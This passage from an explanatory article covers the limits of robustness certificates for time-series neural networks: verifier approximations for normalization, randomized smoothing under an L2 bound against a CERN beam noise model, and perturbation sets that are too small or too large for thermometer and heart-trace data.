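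To avoid this, verifiers need special approximations for the variance, square root and division, and Fink's team left those approximations to future work. Fixed normalization constants would remove the problem, because subtracting and dividing by constants is linear. But the network would then have to handle changes in signal level that normalization currently removes.

Randomized smoothing avoids the equations. A tester can add noise to the raw readings and run the complete software, including normalization and padding. But the method's L2 limit fits the CERN noise model badly. In a window of 300 readings, that model has 900 separate numbers, each between −1 and 1, and an L2 ball that contains every combination has a radius of $\sqrt{900} = 30$. Certifying that radius with 1,000 runs would require smoothing noise about 12 times the maximum size of each number. The shared beam noise alone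 would then be larger than the signal's variation, so the network would have little signal left to classify.

### A correct proof for the wrong changes

A certificate holds only for the perturbation set in its proof, and the proof doesn't establish that this set is realistic. If the CERN beam were twice as noisy as Fink's team estimated, a certificate at the original limit would still be valid, but it wouldn't cover the noise the network received.

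A set that is too small leaves out real faults. Suppose a thermometer drifts steadily by half a degree over a window of 600 readings. The error has an L2 norm of about 7 degrees, nearly six times the largest radius that 1,000 runs can certify with smoothing noise of 0.5 degrees. Before relying on a certificate, an owner can calculate how many recorded faults fall within its limit. If few do, a high certified share is poor evidence that the model is robust to such faults.

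A set that is too large can be worse, because the proof may then guarantee that the model gets some inputs wrong. On a heart trace with 300 readings a second, a DTW band of 4 readings allows shifts of up to 13 milliseconds, which are probably harmless. A band of 60 readings allows a beat to arrive a fifth of a second early. A certificate over that band would prove that a monitor meant to detect early beats misses some of them.
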